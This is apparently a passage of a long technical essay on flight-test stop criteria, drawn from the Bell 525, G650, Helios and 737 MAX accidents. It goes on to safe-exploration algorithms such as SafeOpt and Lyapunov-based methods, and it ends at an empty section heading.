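Bell's engineers had not predicted any of this. Their model of how the structure, the air and the controls interact left out both the scissors mode and the pilot's arm on the collective. They had shaken pilots sideways on a test rig to see how they would move the other control stick, and had given that stick a filter. They did neither for the collective, although this was the first helicopter with a side-stick collective. The scissors mode had appeared in two earlier tests, in hard turns at 145 to 152 knots,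 but the rotor was then at full speed and the vibration soon died away.

### Why the criteria did not stop it

Rotor speed did not fall to its 86 percent limit until about 13.5 seconds into the test. By then the ground team had called for a stop, and vibration of more than 1 g had been shaking the crew for over three seconds. The limit protected the helicopter from a rotor too slow to fly, but the danger in this test came from a speed well above the limit, and the display showed that speed in green.

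Bell had never tested what happened if the rotor speed stayed between 90 and 100 percent on one engine's power, because its engineers expected the rotor to pass through that range briefly. They disagreed about what "briefly" meant. One told investigators that five seconds at a steady rotor speed was too long to count as passing through, while others put the figure at 30 seconds. The display marked the range with a green band, which a pilot would naturally take to mean that it was safe to stay there. Bell had copied the band from an older helicopter, the 429, whose crews had spent about 20 seconds in roughly the same range without trouble.

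The rotor also took longer to recover at higher airspeeds, from 3.4 seconds at 102 knots to 13 seconds at 175. Bell's test pilots thought the crew was lowering the collective more gently at higher airspeeds to avoid overspeeding the rotor or damaging the transmission. They were probably right, but a longer recovery could still keep the rotor longer at rotor speeds nobody had examined. A team with a criterion for recovery time would at least have had to discuss this before flying at 185 knots.

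The ground team's warnings were of limited help, partly because there were so many. As the speed rose, engineers received alerts about loads on the rotors, the tail boom and the mounting of the main rotor, which they expected because these loads increase with speed. Vibration would have been a more useful signal. It had never exceeded 0.3 g in the earlier tests, so a criterion of 0.5 g would not have stopped any of them and, if the vibration grew steadily, would have tripped at about 8 or 9 seconds. Even then, an engineer would have had to notice it, call out and wait for the director to pass on the message, while the crew had only a second or two before the vibration passed 1 g.

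When the call did come, the crew may not have been able to act on it. The two ways to recover were to lower the collective or to leave the training mode and get full power back. Lowering the collective required knowing that the rotor was slow, but the displays were probably unreadable and the warning tone could have meant any of at least 22 things. Bell's specification called for a distinctive sound for low rotor speed, but the sound wasn't ready and the test team decided that the general tone would do. Leaving the training mode meant pressing a button on a touchscreen or turning a switch, and a pilot may miss either one when the cockpit is vibrating at 6 hertz and up to 3 g.

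The missing safeguard would have worked without anyone having to act or call a stop. The engine maker's original software left the training mode automatically when rotor speed fell below 90 percent. Bell removed this function because the tests had to explore lower rotor speeds, and it decided against setting a lower threshold because the test environment was highly controlled. The NTSB listed the missing safeguard among the factors that contributed to the accident, along with the lack of an unmistakable warning for low rotor speed and of protection against the two feedback loops.

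The report's only claim about the safeguard's effect is that full power might have brought the rotor back to normal speed. An automatic exit at 90 percent would have acted no earlier than about 11 seconds, and one at 86 percent no earlier than about 13.5 seconds, so the vibration would already have been severe. A timer on how long the rotor stayed below normal speed could have acted much sooner, but the team would have thought to add one only if it had recognised those speeds as untested.

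Nobody knows why the crew stopped lowering the collective when they did. The cockpit recorder wasn't working, and the law didn't require one on a two-seat experimental helicopter. Bell now records cockpit audio on every test flight that sends data to the ground. It has also filtered the collective, corrected its model and planned an automatic exit from the training mode. Flight testing stopped for more than a year, according to Vertical's *‘Severe vibrations’ caused in-flight breakup of Bell 525 prototype during OEI tests*.

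One of Bell's control engineers suggested that a better order would have been to test low rotor speeds at low airspeed first and then expand from there. Bell had increased airspeed in steps, but it had never treated time at low rotor speed as also needing a build-up.

### Changing a criterion

Fixed criteria will sometimes stop a test for no good reason. Suppose a team monitors 20 measurements, and each has a 1 percent chance of crossing its limit through noise alone at each test point. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at a given point is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 percent. At that rate, a flight of 50 points would have about nine needless stops, and the Bell crew was on its 51st point of the day. Repeating points after needless stops adds risk, and engineers who see a false alarm every few minutes may stop taking alarms seriously. The delay can also end a project,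 as it nearly did with the X-56A.

Widening the limits is one remedy, but requiring stronger evidence is often better. For example, a team could require two consecutive damping readings below the minimum, with the aircraft held at the same speed or slower for the second. The team has to write this rule beforehand too, so that the second reading doesn't become a way to discard the first.

A team can also change a criterion between flights, after the same kind of review that approved it, but should not relax one during a flight. If the minimum damping is 3 percent and the reading is 2.9, the only new evidence is that reading, which suggests that the aircraft is closer to flutter than anyone planned. Someone in the control room may argue, perhaps correctly, that the limit was always too strict. The team can examine that after landing, when engineers can check whether the excitation was too weak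 and compare the result with the model, and people with no stake in finishing the test card can review it. A crew can be stricter than the plan during a flight, since any member can end a test without a written reason.

Bell decided on the ground to remove the automatic exit, and its reason was sound. In the tests at 165 and 175 knots, rotor speed fell to around 90 percent and recovered, so an exit at exactly 90 could easily have cut off good tests. The weakness was that Bell put nothing in its place. The crew already had instructions to stop at 86 percent, and the software could have used the same figure. Reviewers who agree to relax a criterion should therefore ask what it was protecting against and what will provide that protection on the next flight. Relying on the crew to notice is a poor safeguard if the hazard could shake the instruments until nobody can read them.

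## Accidents from misread warnings, untested configurations and undeclared extensions

Like Bell, Gulfstream changed a safeguard during testing. In March 2011 the company was measuring the take-off performance of the G650, a new business jet. The stick shaker, which warns of a stall by rattling the control column, kept interrupting test runs, so the engineers set it to go off at a higher angle of attack. Less than four weeks later, a G650 stalled as it left the runway at Roswell, New Mexico, and the stick shaker went off 1.7 seconds after the stall. The aircraft crashed and burned, killing both pilots and both engineers on board.

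The old setting would also have been too late, because the engineers were wrong about the angle at which the aircraft would stall and had already missed two chances to find this out. In another programme, NASA's solar-powered Helios aircraft broke up in 2003 after a configuration change that its engineers could not analyse adequately. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after Boeing extended an automatic function to new conditions without updating its safety assessment.

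### The G650's two earlier stalls

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, called the angle of attack. Close to the ground, it makes more lift at a given angle but stalls at a smaller one. Gulfstream measured the stall angle high in the air and subtracted an allowance for the ground. At first this was 2 degrees, a figure from wind tunnel tests that the company had also used for earlier aircraft. The NTSB's *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012) gives the predicted and actual stall angles for three take-offs:

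| Take-off | Predicted stall angle near the ground | Actual stall angle |
|---|---|---|
| Flight 88, 16 November 2010 | 12.2° | 11.6° |
| Flight 132, 14 March 2011 | 12.2° | 11.0° |
| Flight 153, 2 April 2011 (the accident) | 13.1° | 11.2° |

The actual angles come from analysis after the accident, but the team had the recordings from the first two flights all along.

On flight 88, the crew was looking for the lowest speed at which the aircraft could leave the ground. The pilot, who had not flown this test in a G650 before, raised the nose 3 degrees too far, and the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right. The other pilot pushed the nose down and they recovered. The team blamed the pilot's technique and immediately repeated the test without trouble. Later that month, the pilot showed colleagues that the angle of attack had peaked at 11.5 degrees. Nobody at the briefing considered whether the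 aircraft had stalled below the predicted angle.

This comparison should have stopped the take-off tests. Raising the nose too far explains how the wing reached 11.5 degrees, but not why the aircraft rolled there, since according to the model the wing still had 0.7 degrees to spare. The team's explanation was natural because the gap was small and the pilot had made a mistake, but the next test depended on the same prediction.

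The second roll came on flight 132, during a take-off with one engine at idle to simulate a failure. This time the pilots said in the cockpit that the aircraft had stalled. The lead test engineer was also worried about a stall and checked the data with one of the pilots after landing. The recorded angle was 11.5 degrees, and the engineer believed the aircraft would not stall below 13. (The NTSB's figure of 12.2 degrees uses the allowance that Gulfstream assumed at the time.) So they ruled out a stall and decided the aircraft had been flying slightly sideways. The yaw damper, which suppresses side-to-side swinging, had been switched off because of an earlier fault.

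Their reasoning was circular because they used the predicted stall angle to reject the evidence that the prediction was wrong. They paused the engine-out take-off tests only until the yaw damper was working again, which had no bearing on whether the predicted angle was right, and resumed them on the day of the accident.

Meanwhile, the predicted stall angle had become even less accurate. The lead engineer misinterpreted results from the lowest-speed tests and reduced the allowance for the ground from 2 degrees to 1.6. The accident flight also used a smaller flap setting, which raised the stall angle in free air by half a degree. Together, the two changes raised the predicted angle by 0.9 degrees. According to the NTSB, the data from flights 88 and 132 were enough to show that the allowance should have been up to about 3.5 degrees.

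The change to the stick shaker probably did the most harm on flight 132. Gulfstream had raised the setting a week earlier, from 85 to 90 percent of the wing's usable range of angles. The roll on flight 132 began at about 86 percent, so the stick shaker did not activate. At the old setting, it would have activated at about the time the aircraft rolled, and the team would have found it much harder to blame the yaw damper.

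### Take-off speeds the aircraft could not reach

The G650 was flying so close to a stall because Gulfstream had also set its take-off speeds too low. The important one was V2, the speed an aircraft should reach by 35 feet up with one engine out. A lower V2 means a shorter take-off, and Gulfstream had promised customers that the G650 could take off in 6,000 feet.

Gulfstream set the G650's V2 at the legal minimum, 1.13 times a reference stall speed. On an earlier model, the GIV, engineers had calculated V2 from the aircraft's performance and got a value slightly below the minimum then in force. The legal minimum therefore became the target, and the aircraft could meet it. Gulfstream assumed the same would be true of the G650, but the rule had since changed, and the G650 was always faster than the new minimum by the time it reached 35 feet.

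The test team treated this as a problem of piloting technique. In February 2011 the crew tried pulling the column back abruptly with 70 to 75 pounds of force, when the legal maximum was 75. The aircraft was still 3 knots too fast. On the day of the accident, the pilot pulled more gently but paused for less and less time at the target nose angle of 9 degrees. All eleven completed take-offs that day were 4 to 12 knots too fast. On the last of them, the aircraft left the ground at 135 knots, so it could gain only one knot during the climb to 35 feet if it was to meet the target of 136 there. It reached 145. On the next run, the pilot didn't pause at 9 degrees at all.

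After the accident, Gulfstream calculated that V2 should have been 150 knots instead of 135, and the lift-off speed 140 instead of 132. Lift increases with the square of speed, so at 132 knots the wing needs a lift coefficient about 12 percent higher than at 140, which the pilot can get only by raising the nose further. The speed error brought the wing closer to a stall, and the error in the predicted stall angle delayed the warning. The NTSB notes that the team could have flown the tests safely without knowing the true stall angle if the speeds had been right.

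The lead engineer had also given the team a stop criterion, which was to abandon a take-off if the nose reached 11 degrees during the initial part. People interpreted "initial" differently, as with "briefly" at Bell, and the limit was not on the test cards. Two take-offs before the accident, the nose passed 11 degrees half a second after lift-off. An engineer on the ground radioed that the pitch was "a little high". The pilot explained that they were trying to hit the target speed, and the team continued. Nobody on the ground was assigned to watch the nose angle or stop a run because of it.

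The NTSB cites a US Naval Test Pilot School manual that requires a team to stop after an unexpected result until it has analysed and explained it. Gulfstream had no adequate process for this, although it had investigated similar rolls on the GIV and its successor, the GV. In those earlier rolls, a wingtip had struck the runway or the aircraft had landed hard, and the FAA was taking part in the tests. The G650 crews recovered cleanly from both of their rolls, and the company gave these much less attention. The director of flight test heard about the second only a few days before the accident, and the head of the G650 programme had not heard about either.

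### Helios and the weight that moved

AeroVironment built Helios, a remotely piloted flying wing with a span of 247 feet, for a NASA research project. In August 2001 it flew to 96,863 feet on solar power, a record for a winged aircraft in level flight. NASA next wanted to keep it flying through the night, so the engineers installed a fuel cell in a pod and hung a hydrogen tank on each side of the wing.

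The new equipment changed where the weight was. In the original design, the weight was spread along the wing in much the same way as the lift, so the two largely cancelled at each point and the wing hardly bent. Suppose that lift and weight are both spread evenly along a wing of span b, and that engineers then move a weight P to the centre. The bending moment there rises from zero to

M = Pb/8.

For Helios, that is about 3,100 foot-pounds for every 100 pounds moved, even though the total weight is unchanged. The tips also bend upwards. This is only a rough guide because the real aircraft carried its loads at several points, but it shows why total weight was a poor measure of how much the aircraft had changed.

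*Investigation of the Helios Prototype Aircraft Mishap* (Noll, Brown and colleagues, 2004) lists this concentration of weight on the same structure as one of two root causes. The other was inadequate analysis methods, which led the team to underestimate the risk of the change. The engineers' tools treated the structure, airflow and controls largely separately and assumed that responses grew in proportion to disturbances. On a wing this flexible, bending changes how the whole aircraft flies, which in turn changes the bending. NASA (2004) summarised the cause as an inability to predict how much more sensitive to turbulence the aircraft had become.

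Helios took off from the Hawaiian island of Kauai at 10:06 on 26 June 2003. The winds appeared to be within limits, though Aviation Safety Network's *Incident AeroVironment Helios Prototype, 26 Jun 2003* says the forecaster had called the flight a "very marginal GO". Cloud shadows reduced the solar power, so the aircraft climbed slowly and spent longer than planned in rough air behind the island.

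At 10:22 and 10:24, turbulence bent the wings upwards much further than normal. The aircraft began to pitch gently up and down, but the motion soon died away. About 30 minutes into the flight, the wings bent upwards again and stayed there. The pitching then grew, and the changes in airspeed roughly doubled with every cycle. That corresponds to a damping ratio of about −0.11, roughly ten times as negative as in the Bell 525's last test. The aircraft exceeded its design speed, and the skin and solar cells tore off the wing. It fell into the sea, but nobody was hurt.

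The two earlier episodes look like clear warnings now, but at the time they could also have suggested that the aircraft was stable, since it had recovered from turbulence twice. Its response to a moderate disturbance did not show how it would respond to a larger or longer one, just as the 1950s tail fluttered only when the crew shook it harder. Turning back might have helped, but it could also have taken the aircraft through more rough air.

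The better chance to stop came before take-off. The altitude record was set by an aircraft with its weight spread out, so the new version needed its own build-up. The team could, for example, have flown it with dummy weights, starting with light ones, and measured how far the wings bent in slightly rougher air each time. Noll and colleagues recommend models that can describe such changes or, failing that, incremental flight tests, and they want future programmes to have the money for more of these tests. Even with a build-up, a series of calm flights could have missed the problem if the wings stayed bent only above a certain load and level of turbulence.

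The accident investigators found that the team had followed its procedures closely and had created most of the world's knowledge about this kind of aircraft, so carelessness is a poor explanation. The X-56A lost on take-off years later had made a similar jump between configurations.

### How MCAS moved to low speed

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is a function in the 737 MAX's flight control computer. It tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing added it because the aircraft might otherwise not have met the rules on how the controls must feel in tight turns at high speed.

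During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft's behaviour near a stall was also unacceptable, and extended MCAS to low speed and to ordinary straight flight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, follows this change through the revisions of the software requirements:

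| Revision | Range covered by MCAS | Safety assessment |
|---|---|---|
| C | High speed only | Boeing analysed failures |
| D | Low speed added during flight tests | Not updated |
| E | The version on the certified aircraft | Not updated |

The panel found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that adding low speeds therefore did not require a new assessment.

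A given movement of the stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so MCAS needs a larger movement to do its job there. If compressibility is ignored, the force varies with the square of the speed, so at half the speed the stabiliser has to move about four times as far. If a fault causes this larger movement and the aircraft then accelerates, the force grows. Checking only the high-speed setting sounds reasonable, because a given movement has more effect there, but it would miss this combination. The panel's chairman, Christopher Hart, wrote that MCAS had evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system", and asked whether poor communication had kept people from considering the consequences.

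A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) puts the combined death toll at 346. The panel was reviewing the aircraft's certification and did not investigate the crashes. The preliminary accident reports indicated that MCAS had activated on both flights and left the stabiliser badly out of position. Both accidents appeared to involve an interaction between MCAS and the angle-of-attack measurement system.

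### What Boeing's safety assessment left out

The certification rules required Boeing to examine what it changed and whatever the change affected. They didn't require it to examine the angle-of-attack system, which was unchanged from the previous 737 and unaffected by MCAS. However, a false angle-of-attack reading could now cause MCAS to move the stabiliser. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommends extending the rules to parts that affect a change, which would have included the angle-of-attack system.

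MCAS had no voting between sensors to reject a bad reading, and its authority was not limited enough to contain the effects of a failure. Boeing analysed only the worst combination of angle-of-attack failures, in which one side failed completely and the other gave a false reading. It had already classed this combination as catastrophic, so it saw no need to repeat the analysis after adding MCAS. It therefore missed that a single false reading had become much more dangerous, because it could now push the nose down as well as cause misleading displays and warnings.

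In the assessment, Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction in one second and respond in another three. MCAS moves the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so in those four seconds it would move it only about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. If the crew took eight seconds, the stabiliser would move twice as far. Boeing judged that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would put the stabiliser back after each.

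The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The panel found no studies to support it, and research on airline pilots had found much longer delays. The crews on the two accident flights were also dealing with several other effects of the failure. They would have had trouble recognising MCAS in any case, because Boeing had removed its description from the draft crew manual in early 2016, around the time of Revision D.

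Boeing also assumed, when calculating the chance of a hazardous MCAS failure, that the aircraft had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the relevant part of its operating envelope. The requirement was a chance of no more than 1 in 10 million, so a system that failed once in 10,000 times could meet it. The panel thought the guidance behind the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing test cases. The figure also doesn't apply if a failure can do harm in ordinary flight, in which case the same system would fail 1,000 times too often to meet the requirement.

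Nobody outside Boeing had a full view of the change. Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but the information reached them in fragments. The certification plans and some safety documents did not describe the extension to low speed, so the FAA could hardly have questioned it. The FAA initially kept responsibility for approving MCAS's system safety documents but later delegated it to Boeing. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers, while the Boeing organisation that carried out delegated work had about 1,500 people. The panel believes that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

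Boeing's engineers extended MCAS deliberately, gave the change a revision letter and flew the aircraft with the new settings. These flights could show whether MCAS improved the handling when it worked, but not what would happen if it activated by mistake with an airline crew that had never heard of it. The panel found no concerns with how MCAS normally worked in its original high-speed role. But the extended function lacked a new analysis, and few of the people who might have asked for one knew about the extension.

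### Which rule would have caught each failure

| Case | Signal | Who had it | Rule that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| G650 | Rolls at angles where the model predicted no stall | Pilots and test engineers | After an unexpected result, stop until someone outside the test team accepts an explanation that fits the measurements |
| Helios | Concentrated weights on a wing designed for spread loads | The project team | Treat a configuration as new if the analysis cannot predict its response, and build up again |
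| 737 MAX | A safety assessment that ended at Revision C | Boeing's engineers | A change in a function's range or authority cancels its safety assessment |

The rule for the 737 MAX would have been the easiest to check, because anyone with both documents could have seen that the assessment covered Revision C and the aircraft had Revision E. But if the rule had only required engineers to consider whether a new assessment was necessary, Boeing would have complied, since it considered this and decided that it wasn't. The rule has to require the new assessment, at least when the range or authority of a safety-critical function grows. A lighter check would be enough for trivial software changes, and requiring a full assessment for those too would soon turn the reviews into a formality.

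The G650 rule requires more judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as unexpected and when an explanation is good enough. A useful test is whether the explanation predicts something the team can check. For example, if the missing yaw damper caused the roll on flight 132, a simulation with the damper off and the wing unstalled should have rolled by the same amount. When Gulfstream made this kind of comparison after the accident, the simulation could not account for the forces on the aircraft unless part of the wing had stalled.

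The Helios engineers would have found it hard to recognise that the rule applied, because they had an analysis that gave them answers. They needed evidence that those answers were still reliable for the new configuration, and the existing flights could not provide it. A team in that position can compare methods that make different assumptions or test the structure on the ground, but a flight with a smaller change may still be the only convincing check.

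All three teams had relied on earlier successes. Gulfstream took its 2-degree allowance and its method of setting take-off speeds partly from earlier aircraft. Helios had already flown higher than any other winged aircraft in level flight. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a version was already flying on a military tanker based on the 767. These successes were good reasons for confidence within the original conditions, but they made the new conditions look more familiar than they were.

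### What the teams could have known

The G650 team had to pick out the discrepancy that mattered from everything else going wrong on a new aircraft, whereas an investigator already knows which one it was and can trace it back through the records. Some of the team's explanations were also partly right. The aircraft on flight 132 was flying slightly sideways, which makes the downwind wing stall first. Published findings differed on how much lift a wing can produce near the ground, and a peer-reviewed 2007 paper supported the lead engineer's assumption. The NTSB found that other manufacturers might not know about the problem either.

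Boeing also had official guidance to support its assumption about reaction times. Its engineers had less excuse for leaving the safety assessment unchanged, since they didn't need to foresee the accidents to know that the function now did more than the assessment covered. The Helios accident was the hardest of the three to foresee, because the analysis that would have revealed the danger did not yet exist.

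We also can't tell from these accidents how often a stricter rule would stop a programme unnecessarily, because investigators don't write long reports about unexplained rolls that turn out to be harmless. A team deciding whether to stop has to weigh a definite delay against a possible danger, and Gulfstream was trying to certify the G650 by the third quarter of 2011. Two days before the accident, the FAA wrote that this schedule was unrealistic.

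The G650's later tests show what stopping would have involved. Gulfstream resumed the take-off tests in December 2011, with higher speeds and a stall warning that accounted for ground effect, and finished them by March 2012. It also increased maximum take-off thrust by 5 percent to offset some of the extra distance. The company said the aircraft could now safely take off within the promised 6,000 feet, using a gentler pull on the column than the one the test pilots had been trying to perfect.

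## Algorithms that widen a safe region from measurements

Test teams decide how far to go next partly by calculation and partly by judgement, but machine-learning researchers have written algorithms that make the whole decision by calculation. These algorithms start from settings already known to be safe, use measurements to work out which neighbouring settings must also be safe, and test only those. Their designers can prove that, with high probability, none of the tests will be unsafe, but the proof depends on assumptions that engineers often cannot check.

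### How far one measurement reaches

Suppose a machine has one adjustable setting, and engineers can measure its safety margin, which must not fall below zero. At setting 1.0 the margin is 0.5. This shows only that setting 1.0 is safe, since the margin could be negative at 1.01. To show that nearby settings are also safe, the engineers need a limit on how fast the margin can change, called a Lipschitz bound. If the bound is L, moving the setting by a distance d lowers the margin by at most L × d. So if the measured margin is m, every setting within m/L of the measured one is safe.

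With a cap of 2, three tests might go like this:

| Setting tested | Measured margin | Clears settings up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 1.25 | 0.3 | 1.40 |
| 1.40 | 0.2 | 1.50 |

The steps shrink from 0.25 to 0.15 to 0.10 because the margin shrinks. The X-56A team also shortened its steps, but it used a predicted flutter speed to decide when. Here the engineers don't need to predict where the limit lies, as long as the cap is right. If each reading could be wrong by up to 0.1, they would subtract 0.1 from each measured margin. The first margin would then count as 0.4, and they could clear settings only up to 1.20.

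Suppose the margin can actually fall at a rate of 10. If it does so from the start, it reaches zero at 1.05, and the second test, which the calculation had cleared, has a margin of −2. A later drop is harder to guard against. The margin could match all three readings in the table and then start to fall at a rate of 10 just after 1.40, reaching zero at 1.42 and −0.8 at 1.50. The engineers would have had no reason to doubt a cap of 2, because the margin fell at average rates of only 0.8 and 0.67 between the earlier tests. Abrupt flutter can develop in the same way.

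A cap of 10 would have kept every test safe, but the first step would have been only 0.05. If the margin falls linearly between the readings, the engineers would have needed about a dozen more tests, instead of two, to reach 1.40.

### SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) turned this reasoning into an algorithm called SafeOpt in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. It searches for the best setting of a system without trying any whose result falls below a safety threshold h. The user supplies the threshold, a cap L on the slope, and a seed set of settings already known to be safe.

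SafeOpt also needs to estimate the results at untried settings. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best estimate and a standard deviation for every setting. A formula called the kernel describes how similar the results at two settings are likely to be. With one common kernel, the standard deviation is 1 everywhere before any measurement. After one exact measurement, it is zero at the measured setting, 0.10 at a distance of 0.1, 0.47 at 0.5 and 0.80 at 1.

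Each round of SafeOpt has five steps:

1. For every setting x, calculate an interval that should contain the true result, μ(x) ± √β · σ(x), where μ is the estimate, σ its standard deviation and β a safety factor.
2. Keep only the part that overlaps with the intervals from all earlier rounds, and call its lower end ℓ(x).
3. Add a setting x′ to the safe set if some x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between them.
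4. Within the safe set, find the settings that could turn out to be the best and those whose measurement could enlarge the set.
5. Test whichever of these has the widest interval, then start again.

SafeOpt's third step uses worst-case values, while its fourth uses the upper ends of the intervals, which are the best case. These optimistic values affect only which of the safe tests is ranked most useful. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that always tests the safe setting whose interval has the highest upper end. The simpler method sometimes got stuck because it passed over mediocre settings near the edge of the safe region, even when better ones lay beyond them.

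SafeOpt cannot cross an unsafe gap, so it will not find the best setting if that setting lies beyond one, as the second stable region does in Saxena and Shrivastava's flutter map. Sui and colleagues therefore promise only the best setting that can be reached safely. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every test meets the threshold, and that after a finite number of tests SafeOpt finds a setting within a chosen distance ε of the best reachable one. The user chooses δ, the permitted chance of failure.

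The theorem requires a safe seed set, a correct upper bound on the slope, and measurement errors of limited size. It also requires an upper bound B on the true function's norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This norm measures how large and irregular the function is relative to the kernel.

The first trials used artificial functions and recorded data, so mistakes could not hurt anyone. In one, SafeOpt recommended films to people whose ratings were already on file, and a film was "unsafe" if the viewer rated it below the average. Another used muscle responses from rats with spinal cord injuries, recorded during 351 electrical stimulations with 126 electrode arrangements. Some arrangements are painful, so a doctor would not want to search them freely. SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable arrangements, while a standard algorithm without the safety rule soon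 chose unsafe ones.

### Shortcuts that remove the guarantee

The safety factor in the original theorem is

β = 2B + 300γ · log³(t/δ),

where t is the number of the test and γ measures how much the tests could reveal about the function. With a 5 percent permitted chance of failure, and γ at only 1, the interval at the tenth test extends more than 200 standard deviations either side of the estimate. An algorithm with such wide intervals would hardly ever leave its seed set.

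Programmers have therefore usually replaced the formula with a fixed two, three or four standard deviations. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested the effect of using two. It generated 10,000 sets of noisy measurements for each of 100 random functions. On average, the true function left its interval somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 sets, though the number varied greatly between functions. It then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a single function, and 2,862 of the runs included an unsafe test. The cap on the slope was correct in these runs, with 10 percent to spare, so the unsafe tests resulted from the narrow intervals.

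Newer formulas give valid intervals that are only slightly wider than the shortcuts, and SafeOpt stayed safe when the researchers ran it with one of these formulas. But the formulas still need a value for B, and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) that engineers cannot currently derive B from what they know about a machine. For example, an engineer may know how quickly a valve can change the pressure in a pipe, but that does not give the norm of the pressure function.

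Their alternative, LoSBO, bases safety only on a cap on the slope and a limit on the measurement error, as in the example with readings wrong by up to 0.1. The Gaussian process still suggests which safe setting to test, but a poor estimate can now only waste tests. This is an improvement because both numbers have a physical meaning that engineers can debate. Engineers may be able to get the cap from physics or a detailed simulation, but they can't safely get it from the tests, because they would already need the cap to safely run the tests that would reveal a steep slope.

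Most of these algorithms also check every point on a grid. With 100 values for each of the six variables of a flight envelope, the grid would have a trillion points. Fiedler and colleagues offer a second version that avoids the grid and works for problems with a moderate number of variables.

### Estimating how irregular the system is

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates B during the tests instead of requiring the user to supply it. After each test, the program generates 1,000 random functions that agree with all the readings so far, apart from noise, and calculates the norm of each. It discards some of the largest norms and takes B from the largest that remains. With few readings, the random functions differ widely and B is large, which keeps the steps short. As readings accumulate, the functions become more alike and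 B falls towards the true value.

The estimate was too low on only two of 200 artificial functions. In another trial, the true norm was 5. SafeOpt ran unsafe tests with B set to 1, and with B set to 25 it was too cautious to find the best setting in the tests available. The new algorithm found that setting safely. It also improved the controller of a real balancing pendulum over 30 tests, all safe.

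With the settings in these experiments, the theorem guarantees only about an 89 percent probability that a whole series of tests is safe. The experiments did better, but few test directors would accept an 11 percent chance of an unsafe test on a crewed aircraft. The theorem also assumes that the true function's norm behaves like a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the 1,000 artificial functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the distribution of real functions, so this assumption is still a prior belief about the system. If the program rarely generates functions that change little up to 1.40 and then drop steeply, its estimate of B will not protect against them.

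They also point out that systems tend to behave least smoothly where they are unsafe. Suppose a deviation is multiplied by a number a at every time step. If a is 0.9999, a deviation of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 after 100,000 steps. If a is 1.0001, it grows to about 22,000. The final deviation changes abruptly between these two settings, although a changes by only 0.0002. An engineer can avoid this problem by measuring a directly, and flutter crews get the same benefit when they measure damping instead of waiting to see how large a vibration becomes. Choosing a smoother quantity to measure may therefore help as much as a better estimate of B.

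Tokmak and colleagues estimate separate norms in small boxes around each test, so a steep region elsewhere does not slow down exploration of a gentle one. This makes the algorithm faster, but their assumption about the random functions then has to hold in every box.

Other recent work has mostly relaxed different assumptions. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows any measurement noise that a computer can sample, but still needs the norm. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) estimates the norm from samples and, in an example with 50 data points, checks the resulting error limits on a fine grid. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) calculates the intervals in a new way and proves safety for each test separately, so the guarantee weakens over a long campaign as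 each test adds a small risk.

Better algorithms probably won't remove the need for prior knowledge entirely. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that no one can certify a way of controlling an unknown system as safe without assuming something about the system's structure. It assumes that an existing model is wrong by no more than a known amount, which resembles the range of permitted errors in the flutterometer.

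### Enlarging a region of stability

Engineers also want to know how far they can disturb a system before its controller can no longer bring it back. The region of attraction is a set of states from which the controller always returns the system to its target without the system leaving the set. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for enlarging the set of states that engineers can prove belong to this region.

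The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If it falls at every time step throughout the region where it is below some level c, the system must end up at the target. For a small invented example, let x be the deviation from the target and suppose that one step later it becomes

0.6x + ax³,

where a is positive but not exactly known. The size of the deviation can serve as the Lyapunov function, and it shrinks if 0.6 + ax² is less than 1. If engineers know only that a is at most 0.8, they can prove stability for deviations up to 0.71. Measurements inside that region might show that a is at most 0.5, which extends the proved region to 0.89 without any change to the controller. A better controller that replaces 0.6 with 0.4 would extend it further, to 1.10.

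Berkenkamp and colleagues do this for systems with several variables. A Gaussian process represents the difference between the engineers' model and the real system, and the Lyapunov function must decrease even in the worst case the process allows. A computer can check only a grid of states, so the method requires a larger decrease at each grid point and uses Lipschitz bounds to cover the states in between. The method then takes a measurement where the uncertainty is greatest, updates the model, improves the controller and recalculates the region. It may try an unfamiliar action only if the next state will still be inside the proved region in the worst case, so that the controller can take over again. The X-56A team similarly relied on the controller to take over again after it froze the aircraft's control surfaces for a few cycles.

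In a simulation, the method trained a small neural network to balance a pendulum. The motor was too weak to recover the pendulum beyond a certain angle, and the starting model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the proved region had grown considerably and was still inside the true one, and the pendulum had never fallen over. However, the experiment used intervals of two standard deviations, the same shortcut that later failed in the trials of SafeOpt. The probability for these intervals applies to each state separately instead of to all of them together, so the simulation's success is weaker evidence for the theorem than it first appears.

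### Checking the model while the system runs

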